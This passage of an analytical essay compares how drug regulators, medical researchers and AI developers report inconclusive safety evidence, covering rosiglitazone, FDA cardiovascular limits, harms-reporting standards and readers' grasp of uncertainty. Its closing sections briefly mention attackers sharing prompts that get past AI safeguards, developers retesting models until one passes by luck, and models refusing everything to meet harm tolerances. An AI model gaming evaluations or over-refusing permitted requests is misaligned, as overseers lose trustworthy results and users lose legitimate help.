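Later surveys suggest that many doctors did not switch to the new text. MGH Center for Women's Mental Health's *Are Clinicians Using the PLLR to Guide Prescribing During Pregnancy?* summarises a survey of 184 clinicians about the rule, known as the PLLR. Only 46% knew that the text had replaced the letters, and 95% said they still used the letters. These percentages may not be typical, because 12% of the clinicians contacted completed the survey. Most pharmacists interviewed for *Medications and pregnancy* wanted to keep letter categories, alone or combined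 with text.

An experiment presented in 2018 directly tested how the letters affect prescribing. The Hospitalist reports that 162 respondents read about four pregnant women who each had a reason to take a particular drug. All respondents saw the new type of text, and a randomly chosen group also saw the old letter. Respondents who saw the letter were more likely to prescribe the drug in all four categories tested, A to D. The difference was significant for categories B and C in one of two statistical analyses and only for B in the other, according to MDedge's *The effect of removing pregnancy drug category labeling* (2018).

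The category letter evidently changed decisions even when doctors had the full text. This is worrying for category C, because the letter adds no evidence of safety. But the experiment does not show that the more cautious doctors made better decisions. The researcher warned that the new text "may be more ambiguous" and could make it harder for pregnant women to get medicines they need. Active bowel disease, for example, itself raises the risk of premature birth.

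None of these studies included a question about what doctors thought the evidence showed, so they measure doctors' use of the text rather than their understanding of it. Experiments on wording are needed to find out which sentences readers mistake for reassurance.

### When the sentence becomes routine

Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication, examined the label section on older patients for 82 drugs approved over three years. For 26 of them (32%), the label stated that the trials had too few older people. For another 44, the trials had enough and found no significant differences. Doctors who see the same statement on about a third of new drugs may stop noticing it, although it still distinguishes those drugs from the rest.

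The sentence may also give doctors no guidance on what to do. Velsipity's US label omits the advice to start older patients on a low dose, as FDA allows when a drug has only one recommended starting dose. The label adds only that the drug reaches similar blood levels in older and younger people. This is useful because older people often clear drugs more slowly, but Velsipity can slow the heartbeat, and similar blood levels do not show whether an older heart reacts differently to the same amount of the drug.

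The Australian text, in NPS MedicineWise's *Consumer medicine information*, gives more advice but is hard to follow. It says that patients over 65 need no change of dose, that data on them are limited, and that doctors should generally be cautious with elderly patients. A doctor may not know what caution means if the dose stays the same. The text could name the side effects to watch for and say how often to check for them.

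If FDA refused to approve a drug until a company had tested it in enough older people, no one could get the drug in the meantime, including older people willing to accept the uncertainty. Requiring the company to state the gap is a reasonable compromise if someone later fills it, but the prescribed sentence does not oblige anyone to do so. The snapshots would not show whether anyone had, because FDA limits them to what was known when it first approved the drug.

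Pregnancy labels offer some evidence on whether disclosing a lack of data leads companies to collect it. Byrne, Saucedo and Spong (2020), in *Evaluation of Drug Labels Following the 2015 Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule*, reviewed the labels of 290 new drugs approved from 2010 to 2019, including later updates. Only 31 (10.7%) had any human data on pregnancy, while 260 had animal data. For breastfeeding, eight had human data and nearly half had no data of any kind. The researchers found no substantial increase in pregnancy data after the 2015 rule took effect.

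Some of those drugs treat diseases that only men get, and the newest had been on the market for only a few months, too short to collect much evidence. A pregnancy registry, which follows women who took a drug while pregnant, can supply the missing data after approval without enrolling pregnant women in a trial. Velsipity's label gives doctors and patients the contact details for its registry. Only 40 of the 290 drugs that Byrne and colleagues reviewed had a registry.

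## Diabetes drugs and the duty to rule out a stated harm

A company can satisfy drug-label rules by stating that it studied too few patients. In 2008, FDA went further for new diabetes drugs and told companies to rule out a specified increase in heart attacks and similar events. This followed a dispute over rosiglitazone (Avandia), a diabetes pill that GlaxoSmithKline had sold since 1999.

### Too few heart attacks in each trial

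The FDA had approved rosiglitazone because it lowered blood sugar. The early trials were too small to show how it affected the heart, although cardiovascular disease causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) combined 42 trials with a total of 27,843 patients. The trials averaged fewer than four heart attacks each. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later collection of 54 rosiglitazone trials, of which 15 had no major cardiovascular events and another 21 had them in only one treatment group.

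Patients taking rosiglitazone had 86 heart attacks, and those in the comparison groups had 72. The combined odds ratio was 1.43 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.98), so the drug appeared to raise the odds of a heart attack by 43%. There were 39 cardiovascular deaths with rosiglitazone and 22 in the comparison groups. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.64, but its interval, from 0.98 to 2.74, just included 1, the value for no difference.

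Adding up the patients from all the trials would have hidden the problem. Heart attacks affected 0.55% of patients taking rosiglitazone and 0.59% of those in the comparison groups, which makes the drug look slightly protective. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, trace such reversals to trials with unequal groups. One of the longer trials had twice as many patients on other drugs as on rosiglitazone, while the shorter trials had more patients on rosiglitazone. Patients followed for longer have more heart attacks whatever they take, so this imbalance inflated the rate in the comparison groups.

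Nissen and Wolski avoided this by comparing patients only with others in the same trial. If two-thirds of a trial's patients took rosiglitazone and three patients had heart attacks, two of the three should have been taking it if the drug made no difference. The combined odds ratio is

exp(Σ(*O* − *E*) / Σ*V*)

where *O* is the number of heart attacks among patients taking rosiglitazone in each trial, *E* is the number expected if the drug made no difference, and *V* is the variance of *O*, a measure of how much it varies by chance. The published interval implies that these patients had about 13 more heart attacks than expected, 86 instead of 73. Three or four fewer would have made the result non-significant. Nissen and Wolski warned that small changes in how doctors classified events could affect the odds ratios.

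### The dispute over trials with no events

Nissen and Wolski left out six trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes. *O*, *E* and *V* are all zero for such a trial, so including it adds nothing to the calculation.

Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, found 12 trials of this kind and included them by calculating the difference in risk instead of the odds ratio. The increases in heart attacks (P = 0.06) and cardiovascular deaths (P = 0.16) were then not significant. Both were significant when they used odds ratios and limited the analysis to comparisons where the groups differed only in rosiglitazone. They concluded that reasonable choices of method could make either result significant or not.

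A trial with no heart attacks is evidence that they were rare among its patients, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the drug doubled their risk. Leaving such a trial out is therefore misleading when estimating how many people the drug harms, although it is defensible when estimating a ratio. For comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the only difference in treatment, Friedrich and colleagues estimated one extra heart attack for every 476 patients treated, with an interval from one in 244 to one in 10,000. That range is more useful to a doctor than knowing whether the P value was above or below 5%.

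### What later trials and regulators concluded

In 2000, the European regulator asked for a long-term trial of rosiglitazone's effects on the heart, according to *Thiazolidinediones*. The trial, RECORD, enrolled 4,447 patients and followed them for an average of 5.5 years. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the final results as hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. The ratio was 0.99 (interval 0.85 to 1.16) for cardiovascular hospitalisation or death and 1.14 (interval 0.80 to 1.63) for heart attacks. The heart attack result was inconclusive because there were too few heart attacks.

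*Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* summarises RECORD as having found no increased risk of heart attack, although the data were compatible with an increase of 63%. The FDA later asked researchers at Duke University to re-examine the trial's data, and they confirmed the original findings. Their work could settle doubts about how the investigators had classified events, but could not make up for the small number of heart attacks.

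Regulators had to act before the question was settled. In July 2007, FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence showed an increased risk, and FDA added a prominent warning to the label that year. Rosiglitazone was later withdrawn in Europe and heavily restricted in the United States, according to *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease*. FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, after the Duke review.

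*Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) re-examined the question using records of individual patients, which were available for 33 trials with 21,156 patients. In those trials, rosiglitazone raised the risk of a combined set of cardiovascular events by 33%, according to the Australian medical journal MJA. The link was clearest for heart failure. The risk of heart attack was also higher in every analysis, but the strength of the evidence varied, according to a summary by Britain's NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, and the drug's effect on heart attacks was still uncertain more than 20 years after it went on sale.

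### An upper limit instead of a significance test

In December 2008, the FDA told companies to compare cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes among patients taking a new diabetes drug with those in a comparison group. Before approval, the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. A drug whose true ratio was exactly at a limit had a 2.5% chance of meeting that limit.

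With two groups of equal size and *E* events in total, the upper end of the interval is roughly

estimated ratio × e^(3.92/√*E*)

If a trial has 20 events, ten in each group, the estimated ratio is 1 but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is 2.4. With an even split, it takes about 45 events to bring the upper end below 1.8 and about 225 to bring it below 1.3. Because companies cannot count on an even split, they need about 122 events to give a harmless drug a 90% chance of meeting the first limit, and 611 for the second.

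| Events in the trial | Chance of "no significant increase" if the drug raises risk by 50% | Chance that a harmless drug passes the 1.8 limit | Chance that a harmless drug passes the 1.3 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 26% | 8% |
| 50 | 70% | 55% | 15% |
| 122 | 39% | 90% | 30% |
| 611 | 0.1% | over 99% | 90% |

If a trial recorded only 20 events, a company whose drug raised the risk by 50% could probably report "no significant increase". Under FDA's rule, even a harmless drug would usually fail in a trial of that size. A company that believed its drug was harmless therefore had a reason to run a larger trial.

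Whether a drug passes depends heavily on which harm the limit covers. In RECORD, the upper end of the confidence interval was 1.16 for hospitalisation or death, which would have met both the 1.8 and 1.3 limits. For heart attacks it was 1.63, which would have met only the 1.8 limit. The size of the limit is also a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. If 2% of patients normally have an event each year, a ratio of 1.3 means six extra events a year for every 1,000 patients. In a trial with 611 events, a drug that raised the risk by 50% would have about a 62% chance of passing the 1.8 limit, but would almost certainly fail the 1.3 limit.

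### What the required trials found

AJMC's *Deeper dive into rosiglitazone data reveals link to CV risk* describes the trials that followed as large and expensive. If 2% of patients have an event each year, collecting 611 events takes about 30,000 patient-years, or 10,000 patients followed for three years. To get results sooner, companies mostly enrolled people who already had heart disease or were at high risk of it, so the results are less informative about patients at low risk.

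A trial of saxagliptin enrolled 16,492 patients and easily met the stricter limit, with a ratio of 1.00 and an interval from 0.89 to 1.12. The trial was also large enough to reveal that patients taking the drug were 27% more likely to be hospitalized for heart failure, but FDA's limits applied to a combined measure that did not include such hospitalizations. A company could therefore rule out the stated harm while its drug caused a related one.

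In 2015, a trial of empagliflozin with 7,020 patients unexpectedly found that the drug reduced the main cardiovascular events by 14% and hospital admissions for heart failure by 35%. According to AJMC, companies had designed these trials only to show that the drugs did no harm, and then ran dedicated heart failure trials of this class of drugs.

By 2020, none of the completed trials had shown that a new diabetes drug increased the risk of heart attacks or strokes, and FDA proposed replacing the limits. Its draft guidance instead asked for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a drug before approval, including minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease.

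This lets companies avoid the largest trials, but it guarantees only a certain amount of data, regardless of the results. Suppose 1% of patients have an event each year and the comparison group is as large as the group taking the drug. The company would see about 80 events, and even if they were split evenly between the two groups, the upper end of the interval would be about 1.55. Accepting that uncertainty is reasonable for a drug closely related to ones that have passed large trials, but harder to justify for the first drug of a new class.

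### Reporting harms instead of "safety"

FDA's limits covered one group of harms, but a trial may record hundreds of others. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) set out how researchers should report all of them in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*. They advise against the word "safety" because it can play down harms or suggest that there were none. A researcher who calls a drug "safe" may mean only that its benefits seem to outweigh its harms. Patients who helped write the standard felt that "side effect" also plays down harms.

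Under the standard, researchers should report how many people they analysed in each trial group and how many had each harm. They should give the absolute and relative differences between groups, with a measure of precision such as a 95% interval. If no harms occurred, they should report zero. If they leave out an outcome, they should explain why and say where to find the data. Junqueira and colleagues also warn that combining minor harms with serious ones, such as bruising with bleeding, can hide the serious ones.

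A trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide shows why readers need both relative and absolute differences. Ten of 4,717 patients on the drug developed pancreatitis, compared with seven of 4,715 on the placebo. The risk ratio is 1.43, the same as the odds ratio for heart attacks with rosiglitazone, but its confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 3.75. The confidence interval for the absolute difference has an upper end of only about two extra cases per 1,000 patients. Nobody in either group developed thyroid cancer, so no ratio can be calculated, but the researchers reported the zero and the number of patients. A reader can therefore use the rule of three to put the upper bound on the risk for patients taking the drug at about 6 in 10,000.

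CONSORT 2025, the general checklist for trials, now includes much of this. Hopewell and colleagues ask researchers to explain how they defined and looked for harms, and to report all harms in each group. Their checklist has no separate item for explaining omitted outcomes or reporting zero events. Neither standard requires researchers to state the largest increase in harm they would accept, so even when a trial complies fully, readers could still have to decide for themselves whether its result is reassuring.

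### How often researchers comply

Compliance with the harms standard has been poor since its first version appeared in 2004. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) examined seven studies of compliance covering almost 800 trials and found reporting inconsistent and at times very poor. Junqueira and colleagues examined a later set of 522 trials, in which compliance with individual items ranged from 9% to 69%.

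Phillips, Hazell and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 184 drug trials published in four leading medical journals in 2015 and 2016. None cited the harms standard. In 47% of the trials, researchers tested harms for statistical significance although the trials were too small for such tests. Only 20% gave an interval for the difference between groups for any harm. In 24%, readers could not tell whether no serious harms had occurred or the researchers had left them out.

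In one of the trials, 14 patients taking clopidogrel, a blood-thinning drug, had an adverse event, compared with 19 taking a placebo. The researchers reported that "No significant increase in adverse events was observed". Phillips and colleagues calculated that the trial had 13% power to detect a difference of the size observed. That figure adds little to the P value, since both come from the same observed difference. The confidence interval, which is more useful, ran from 17 percentage points fewer patients with adverse events to 6.6 points more. That would satisfy someone willing to accept an increase of ten points, but not someone willing to accept only five.

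Non-significant harms are also less likely to reach readers who see only the abstract. *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm* (Bernal-Delgado and Fisher, 2008) reviewed 363 trials from 2003. Abstracts mentioned harm 76% of the time when the main text reported a statistically significant harm, but only 47% of the time when the harm was not significant.

*Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* (Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li, 2021) lists reasons researchers gave in interviews for leaving out harms, including having "too few events worth reporting". One anonymous researcher admitted dropping data that showed an increase in harm: "we ditched it because we weren't expecting it".

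Such omissions also weaken later analyses that combine trials. Nissen and Wolski took 35 of their 42 trials from GlaxoSmithKline's public registry, and 26 of those had never been published. If the company had left out every trial with only one or two heart attacks, they would have had far fewer trials to combine.

Registries can make omissions less common. *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* compares the registry entries and published articles for 68 trials of COVID-19 drugs. Every registry entry gave the number of deaths, but 14 of the articles (21%) did not. The registry recorded zero deaths for 21 trials, but only 12 articles reported zero, so some of the missing numbers were probably zeros.

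More recent reviews give little sign of improvement. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* (Behroozian, Ripan and colleagues, 2024) checked 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery against the 2022 standard. The median trial met 33% of the applicable items. Two trials reported the size and precision of their effects, and none of the reports gave a reason for omitting outcomes. Only three of the 58 were published after the update, so the review cannot show whether it helped. *Trials special series* (Phillips and Cornelius, 2025), which introduces a series of articles on the subject, still described the analysis and reporting of harms as "rudimentary".

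### What carries over to AI models

A developer could adopt an upper limit for a new model much more cheaply than a drug company can. If both the old and the new version give harmful answers to 1% of prompts, collecting 611 harmful answers takes about 61,000 prompts, which mostly requires computing time. Tests on people are harder. A new trial would need about 1,700 people for a 90% chance of bringing the upper end below 1.8, assuming that the chatbot made no difference and that people succeeded as often as those without AI in the eight-week laboratory trial of chatbots.

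The FDA's two stages suit AI less well than drugs because models change quickly. A drug remains the same molecule during a five-year trial, whereas a developer may replace a model within months, before a long study is finished. Combining results from successive versions would provide more data but would assume that the versions are equally harmful, which is what the evaluator wants to find out. Developers can also adjust a model that fails and test it again. If ten successive versions were all exactly at the limit, there would be a 22% chance that at least one passed by luck. An evaluator would need to count the failed attempts and correct for them.

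Random assignment makes the two groups in a drug trial comparable even when the patients are not typical of everyone who will take the drug. Running the same prompts on two models also makes a fair comparison, but only for those prompts, which are not a random sample of what users ask. A new model could pass a limit of 1.3 on a developer's test set and still be several times as harmful as the old one in a language or on a topic that the set barely covers.

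Attackers make the problem worse because, unlike heart attacks in a drug trial, misuse of AI models is deliberate. People look for prompts that get past the safeguards and share the ones that work. A model can stay within an upper limit against every attack known on the day of the test and exceed it a week later, without any change to the model.

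## How readers understand statements of no evidence

Readers may take a result as a finding of safety even when the company publishes an uncertainty interval and admits that its trial was small. Headlines about OpenAI's biology trial left out most of its caution, and many doctors kept using FDA's letter categories for pregnancy risk after the agency had replaced them with text. Researchers have also asked readers what they think such results mean, mostly using medical findings and official statistics.

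### Trained readers and the 5% cutoff

McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, surveyed leading academics, including the editorial board of *Psychological Science* and researchers who had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one question, they described one group of patients who had lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and another who had lived an average of 7.5 months, then asked which group had lived longer on average. When the description included a P value of 0.27, many respondents did not choose the 8.2-month group.

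McShane and Gal asked about the patients in the study to make the point that a P value should not change anyone's answer about those patients. They worded some of the answer options to refer only to them. Readers could still object that this was a trick question, because a P value suggests that the researcher wants a conclusion about patients in general. That objection is weaker when the question is about what would probably happen to future patients, and McShane and Gal found the same focus on the 5% cutoff when they asked that.

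*Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (McShane and Gal, 2017) reports that statisticians make the mistake too. In one question, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, with a P value of 2.5%. Respondents had to say which drug they would take to maximize their own chance of recovery. The answer is drug A, and would still be drug A if the P value were higher. An eight-point gap has a P value of 2.5% with about 400 patients per group and about 26% with 100 per group. With the smaller trial, a patient has less reason to be confident that drug A is better, but still has reason to choose it.

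A real trial of a sedative found a gap of the same size. *Statistical Errors in the Medical Literature* criticizes the trial's report in the medical journal *JAMA*, which described death rates of 22.8% with the drug and 30.8% without it as "not significantly different". That is literally true, but the data were compatible with anything from roughly 20 percentage points fewer deaths with the drug to five points more. A reader who treats the cutoff as McShane and Gal's respondents did would conclude that the drug made no difference.

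### How often authors write "no effect"

Authors sometimes tell readers that there was no effect when they only failed to find a significant one. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 63 interpretations of non-significant results in the abstracts of papers. Eighteen of them (29%) claimed that there was no effect, as in "Partial rewarding does not improve training efficacy". The other 45 had a caveat or were ambiguous. This classification was lenient, since the 45 included a statement that results "suggest capuchin monkeys do not engage in indirect reciprocity", which many readers would probably remember as a finding that the monkeys don't.

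Pawel and colleagues found that many "null results" in three large replication projects were inconclusive, in both the original studies and the replications.

Reviewers who combine several studies often have to choose how to describe a lack of evidence. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* covers 852 reviews published over 12 months by Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. In 494 of them (58%), the reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to support or refute using at least one treatment.

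When findings are inconclusive, authors sometimes lean toward "effective" rather than "no effect". *Does TENS Reduce the Intensity of Acute and Chronic Pain?* examined 169 reviews of a treatment that sends small electric currents through the skin. Many reviewers described inconclusive findings positively, with phrases like "might be effective, despite a paucity of data". Only a minority used a negative phrase such as "no evidence of benefit". One explanation is that reviewers lean toward the answer they hope for. If so, AI developers testing for harm would tend to lean toward "no effect", because they hope to find none.

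### Negative screening results

Medical screening resembles safety testing in that most results are clean and the test misses some cases. *Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results* describes a survey in which almost a quarter of women with a normal result thought it meant they definitely did not have cervical cancer.

Suppose 2 in 1,000 people have a cancer and a test catches half of the cases. A negative result then lowers a person's risk to about 1 in 1,000. That risk is low mostly because the cancer was already rare. Someone who thinks the result rules out cancer greatly overestimates what the test showed, and may be slower to act on a symptom.

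*The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* reports interviews with people who had tested negative for hidden blood in their stool and later learned that they had bowel cancer. They described the negative result as "an all clear" or said that they had "passed", and they had not questioned its reliability when the letter came. The screening materials included a disclaimer encouraging people to watch for symptoms between tests. Some interviewees acknowledged it, but only after more thought.

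A printed warning about the remaining risk is therefore not always enough. The interviews cannot show how often such a warning works, because the researchers spoke only to people who had developed cancer and so missed anyone who had heeded it and stayed healthy. They also asked people to recall how they had felt before the diagnosis, and the diagnosis may have changed those memories.

### When nobody states the quality of the evidence

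A safety report that omits its sample size leaves readers to guess how good the evidence is. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) tested what people assume when they aren't told. American adults saw a graphic in which eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. Some versions included a label from GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence.

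In the first experiment, 949 people saw evidence labelled "high" or "low". Those who saw "low" rated the information 0.62 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. They also thought eye protection was less effective and were slightly less willing to wear it.

The second experiment had 1,191 participants and added a version without a label. Average trust was 4.07 with the "low" label, 4.48 with no label and 4.68 with the "high" label. The difference between "low" and no label was statistically significant, but the difference between "high" and no label was not. Schneider and colleagues concluded that without a label, people responded to the evidence "as if it was high quality".

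This repeats the mistake of treating "not significant" as "no difference". The interval for the gap between "high" and no label runs from about zero to 0.42 points, so the gap could be as large as the one that was significant. The unlabelled group was closer to "high" than to "low" by 0.21 points, but the interval for that figure is about −0.2 to 0.6. People may have assumed that the evidence was of medium quality. The experiment does show that they trusted weak evidence more when it wasn't labelled as weak.

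GRADE used to rate the "quality" of evidence and now prefers "certainty", which sounds less like a criticism of the researchers. In the first experiment, Schneider and colleagues found no significant difference between the two words in trust, perceived effectiveness or willingness to wear eye protection. Participants rated "quality" slightly easier to understand, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, but the researchers did not test what participants thought either word meant.

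### Plain language and GRADE language

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, tested how well people understand statements of uncertainty. They ran two parallel trials, in the United States and Norway, and analysed answers from 995 adults who did not regularly wear glasses. Each person read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The summary described the uncertainty in GRADE's language, in plain language or not at all, and either included or omitted a margin of error. The plain version used "not very confident" instead of "moderate uncertainty".

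| Without a margin of error | No statement | GRADE language | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly how sure to be of the benefit, US | 21% | 33% | 37% |
| Same question, Norway | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Agreed that not enough is known, US | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Same question, Norway | 81% | 79% | 82% |

Across both countries, plain language roughly doubled the odds of people agreeing that not enough was known (odds ratio 2.05, interval 1.17 to 3.57). All the improvement came from the United States. In Norway, most people agreed even without a statement, which left little room to improve.

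Holst and colleagues concluded that plain language, "but not GRADE language", was better than saying nothing. Their results favor plain language over saying nothing, but do not show that GRADE language fails. The odds ratio for GRADE language was 1.34, with an interval from 0.79 to 2.28, so it may have helped almost as much as plain language or not at all. A direct comparison of the two is also inconclusive. On the question about the benefit, about seven percentage points more people answered correctly with plain language than with GRADE language, with an interval from four points fewer to 18 more.

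The results for harms are more worrying for safety reporting. Only 14% of the Norwegians and 31% of the Americans correctly understood how uncertain the evidence was about whether wearing glasses could cause important harms. Neither plain language nor GRADE language clearly improved understanding, although the intervals do not rule out a moderate improvement. Wording that helps readers understand uncertainty about benefits may therefore not work for harms.

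Most people also misread the margin of error. Among those who saw it, 27% correctly answered that glasses might reduce the chance of infection a little or increase it a little, compared with 2% of those who did not see it. Adding the margin to plain language also led more people to call the evidence "very unsure", which overstated the doubt.

These figures may be optimistic. Holst and colleagues excluded a quarter of the American participants for reasons such as finishing in under three minutes or failing attention checks. Many people who read about a safety test in the news are probably no more attentive than the excluded participants.

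### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers and officials may worry that admitting doubt will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third instead read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read about tigers in India or global temperatures.

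*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. The text stated that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each format changed people's ratings compared with the figure alone.

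| Rating | Range, van der Bles | Words, van der Bles | Range, Kerr | Words, Kerr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure is | +0.43 | +0.88 | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the source | about 0 | −0.21 | about −0.05 | −0.09 |

People trusted the figure slightly less when they saw a range and noticeably less when they read the sentence. A range hardly changed their trust in the source. Both teams therefore recommend giving a range where possible.

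But ranges may reduce trust less partly because readers notice less uncertainty. In the 12-country experiment, the sentence reduced trust in the figure about 1.7 times as much as the range did, but it also conveyed about twice as much uncertainty. In a second experiment by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in Britain, some participants read that an average of 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week. Their rating of the uncertainty was almost the same with a range of 439 to 698 (3.70 out of seven) as without it (3.72). Adding a sentence raised the rating to 4.54.

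Readers should trust an inconclusive safety figure somewhat less once they learn how little it rules out, as when a model was tested on thirty prompts in a language and gave no harmful answers. Admitting this uncertainty should not also reduce their trust in the organization. In these experiments it did so slightly or not at all, even when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

Readers may also notice a range without noticing how wide it is. Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the range around the unemployment figure, and made matching changes to the sentence. They reported that the size of the uncertainty did not affect how uncertain people thought the figure was. The P value was 0.055, so "did not affect" is too strong, but any effect was small compared with the difference between giving a range and giving a sentence. They suggest that people may not have known whether a given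 range was wide or narrow. Readers who don't know what increase in harm would matter could have the same difficulty with a risk ratio whose interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

In another of the experiments, very mild wording had no detectable effect. Participants who read that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000" rated the figure as no more uncertain than those who read it without "estimated", although the 95% interval for the fall ran from 17,000 to 215,000.

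Van der Bles and colleagues also tested a range in a real article on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about the unemployment rate. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure slightly less certain (by 0.19 standard deviations) than those who saw only 3.9%. The researchers found no significant difference in trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers had chosen to answer a survey and already thought highly of the statisticians, so the result may not apply to a more suspicious audience.

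### From health messages to AI safety reports

None of these experiments used a report on an AI model, but the mistakes that very different readers share are the most likely to carry over. Medical researchers, psychologists and statisticians all treated the 5% cutoff as a dividing line, so there is little reason to expect officials or journalists to avoid this mistake when they read about uplift trials. If a model report omits sample sizes, readers will probably also give a small test too much credit, as people did with the unlabelled evidence on eye protection.

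The findings on trust are harder to apply to AI developers, who profit from reassuring results. Participants rated civil servants, statisticians or the writers of an official report, none of whom had an obvious stake in the figure. Readers might give a developer extra credit for admitting doubt, or they might suspect it of hiding something worse. Readers' strong opinions about AI may matter less. When van der Bles and colleagues used immigration figures, people who favored immigration trusted the numbers more overall, but the researchers found no sign that they reacted differently to the uncertainty.

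How people respond may also depend on whether the doubt concerns a benefit or a harm. In Norway, 23% of people who read no statement about uncertainty said they would probably wear glasses or recommend them during a surge in infections. The share was 14 to 19 percentage points lower among those who read the plain-language version. Doubt about a benefit gave them a reason not to start something new. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and reads that a test for harm was inconclusive would have to stop using it to be equally cautious, and may carry on instead.

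## What the cases share and how to report an inconclusive result

In every case so far, evaluators had too little data and had to decide what to tell readers about the remaining uncertainty. The last column of this table lists who would be harmed by a wrong conclusion.

| Case | What was scarce | What the report did | Which way doubt was resolved | Who pays for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team test sets | Prompts, given how rare the harm is | Stated that testers saw no harmful outputs | Toward safety | Victims of misuse |
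| Laboratory trial of chatbots | Novices who finished the core tasks (9 of 153) | Put the wide interval in a table and "did not substantially increase" in the abstract | Toward no effect | The public |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Tasks too hard for the model | Called outside tests "consistent with" the developer's view | Toward the expected trend | The public |
| Claude Opus 4 | Evidence to rule out help with weapons | Admitted the doubt and added safeguards | Toward danger | The developer, and scientists whose work the filters block |
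| London face recognition | People falsely matched (7 in the 2022 test) | Called the system "equitable" | Toward fairness | People the police wrongly stop |
| New York hiring audits | Applicants in small groups | Left out the impact ratio | No verdict, and the tool stays in use | Mostly Indigenous applicants |
| Drug labels | Older patients and pregnancies | Stated the gap | Left to the doctor | Patients |
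| Diabetes drugs after 2008 | Heart attacks and strokes | Had to rule out a stated increase | Toward danger | Companies, and patients waiting for a harmless drug |

Inconclusive results were mostly interpreted in favor of whoever ran or paid for the test, while the people whom a mistake would harm had no say in how large the test was. The laboratory trial doesn't fit this pattern well. A nonprofit ran it, and its abstract still leaned toward "no effect", so habit may influence these interpretations as much as self-interest does. An inconclusive result was treated as a sign of danger only for Claude Opus 4 and the diabetes drugs, and in both cases a written rule already required this.

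A developer can usually fix a shortage of model responses by running more prompts, but studies with human participants are expensive. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a test set at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the cost of an uplift trial with enough statistical power at millions. Other shortages get worse as the technology improves. More accurate face recognition produces fewer errors from which to measure a disparity, and as models become more capable, evaluators run out of tasks that the models fail.

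In the reporting method described here, the evaluator declares a tolerance before testing, publishes the counts and bounds for every category, gives each category one of four verdicts, and states what data would settle the inconclusive ones. The same steps work for subgroups.

### Declaring a tolerance before testing

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 60 prompts in some category, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 4.9%. An evaluator who sets the acceptable failure rate after seeing this result can choose 5% and report a pass. To prevent this, Kaur recommends that before deciding whether to release a model, developers publicly register the harm categories, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria.

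The tolerance is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, so statistics cannot determine it. It should depend on how severe the harm is and how often users will make such requests. If users send 10,000 harmful requests of one kind each day, a failure rate of 1% means 100 harmful answers a day. That might be acceptable for crude insults but not for instructions for making a nerve agent.

A developer that releases a model has accepted some rate of harmful answers, whether or not it publishes that rate. Developers may not want to publish it because critics will quote it, but outsiders can argue about the rate only if they know it.

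A model that refused every request would meet any tolerance for harmful answers. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for applicants to a $5 million grant program, Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to count excessive refusals as failures alongside harm. An evaluation needs a separate tolerance for each kind of failure.

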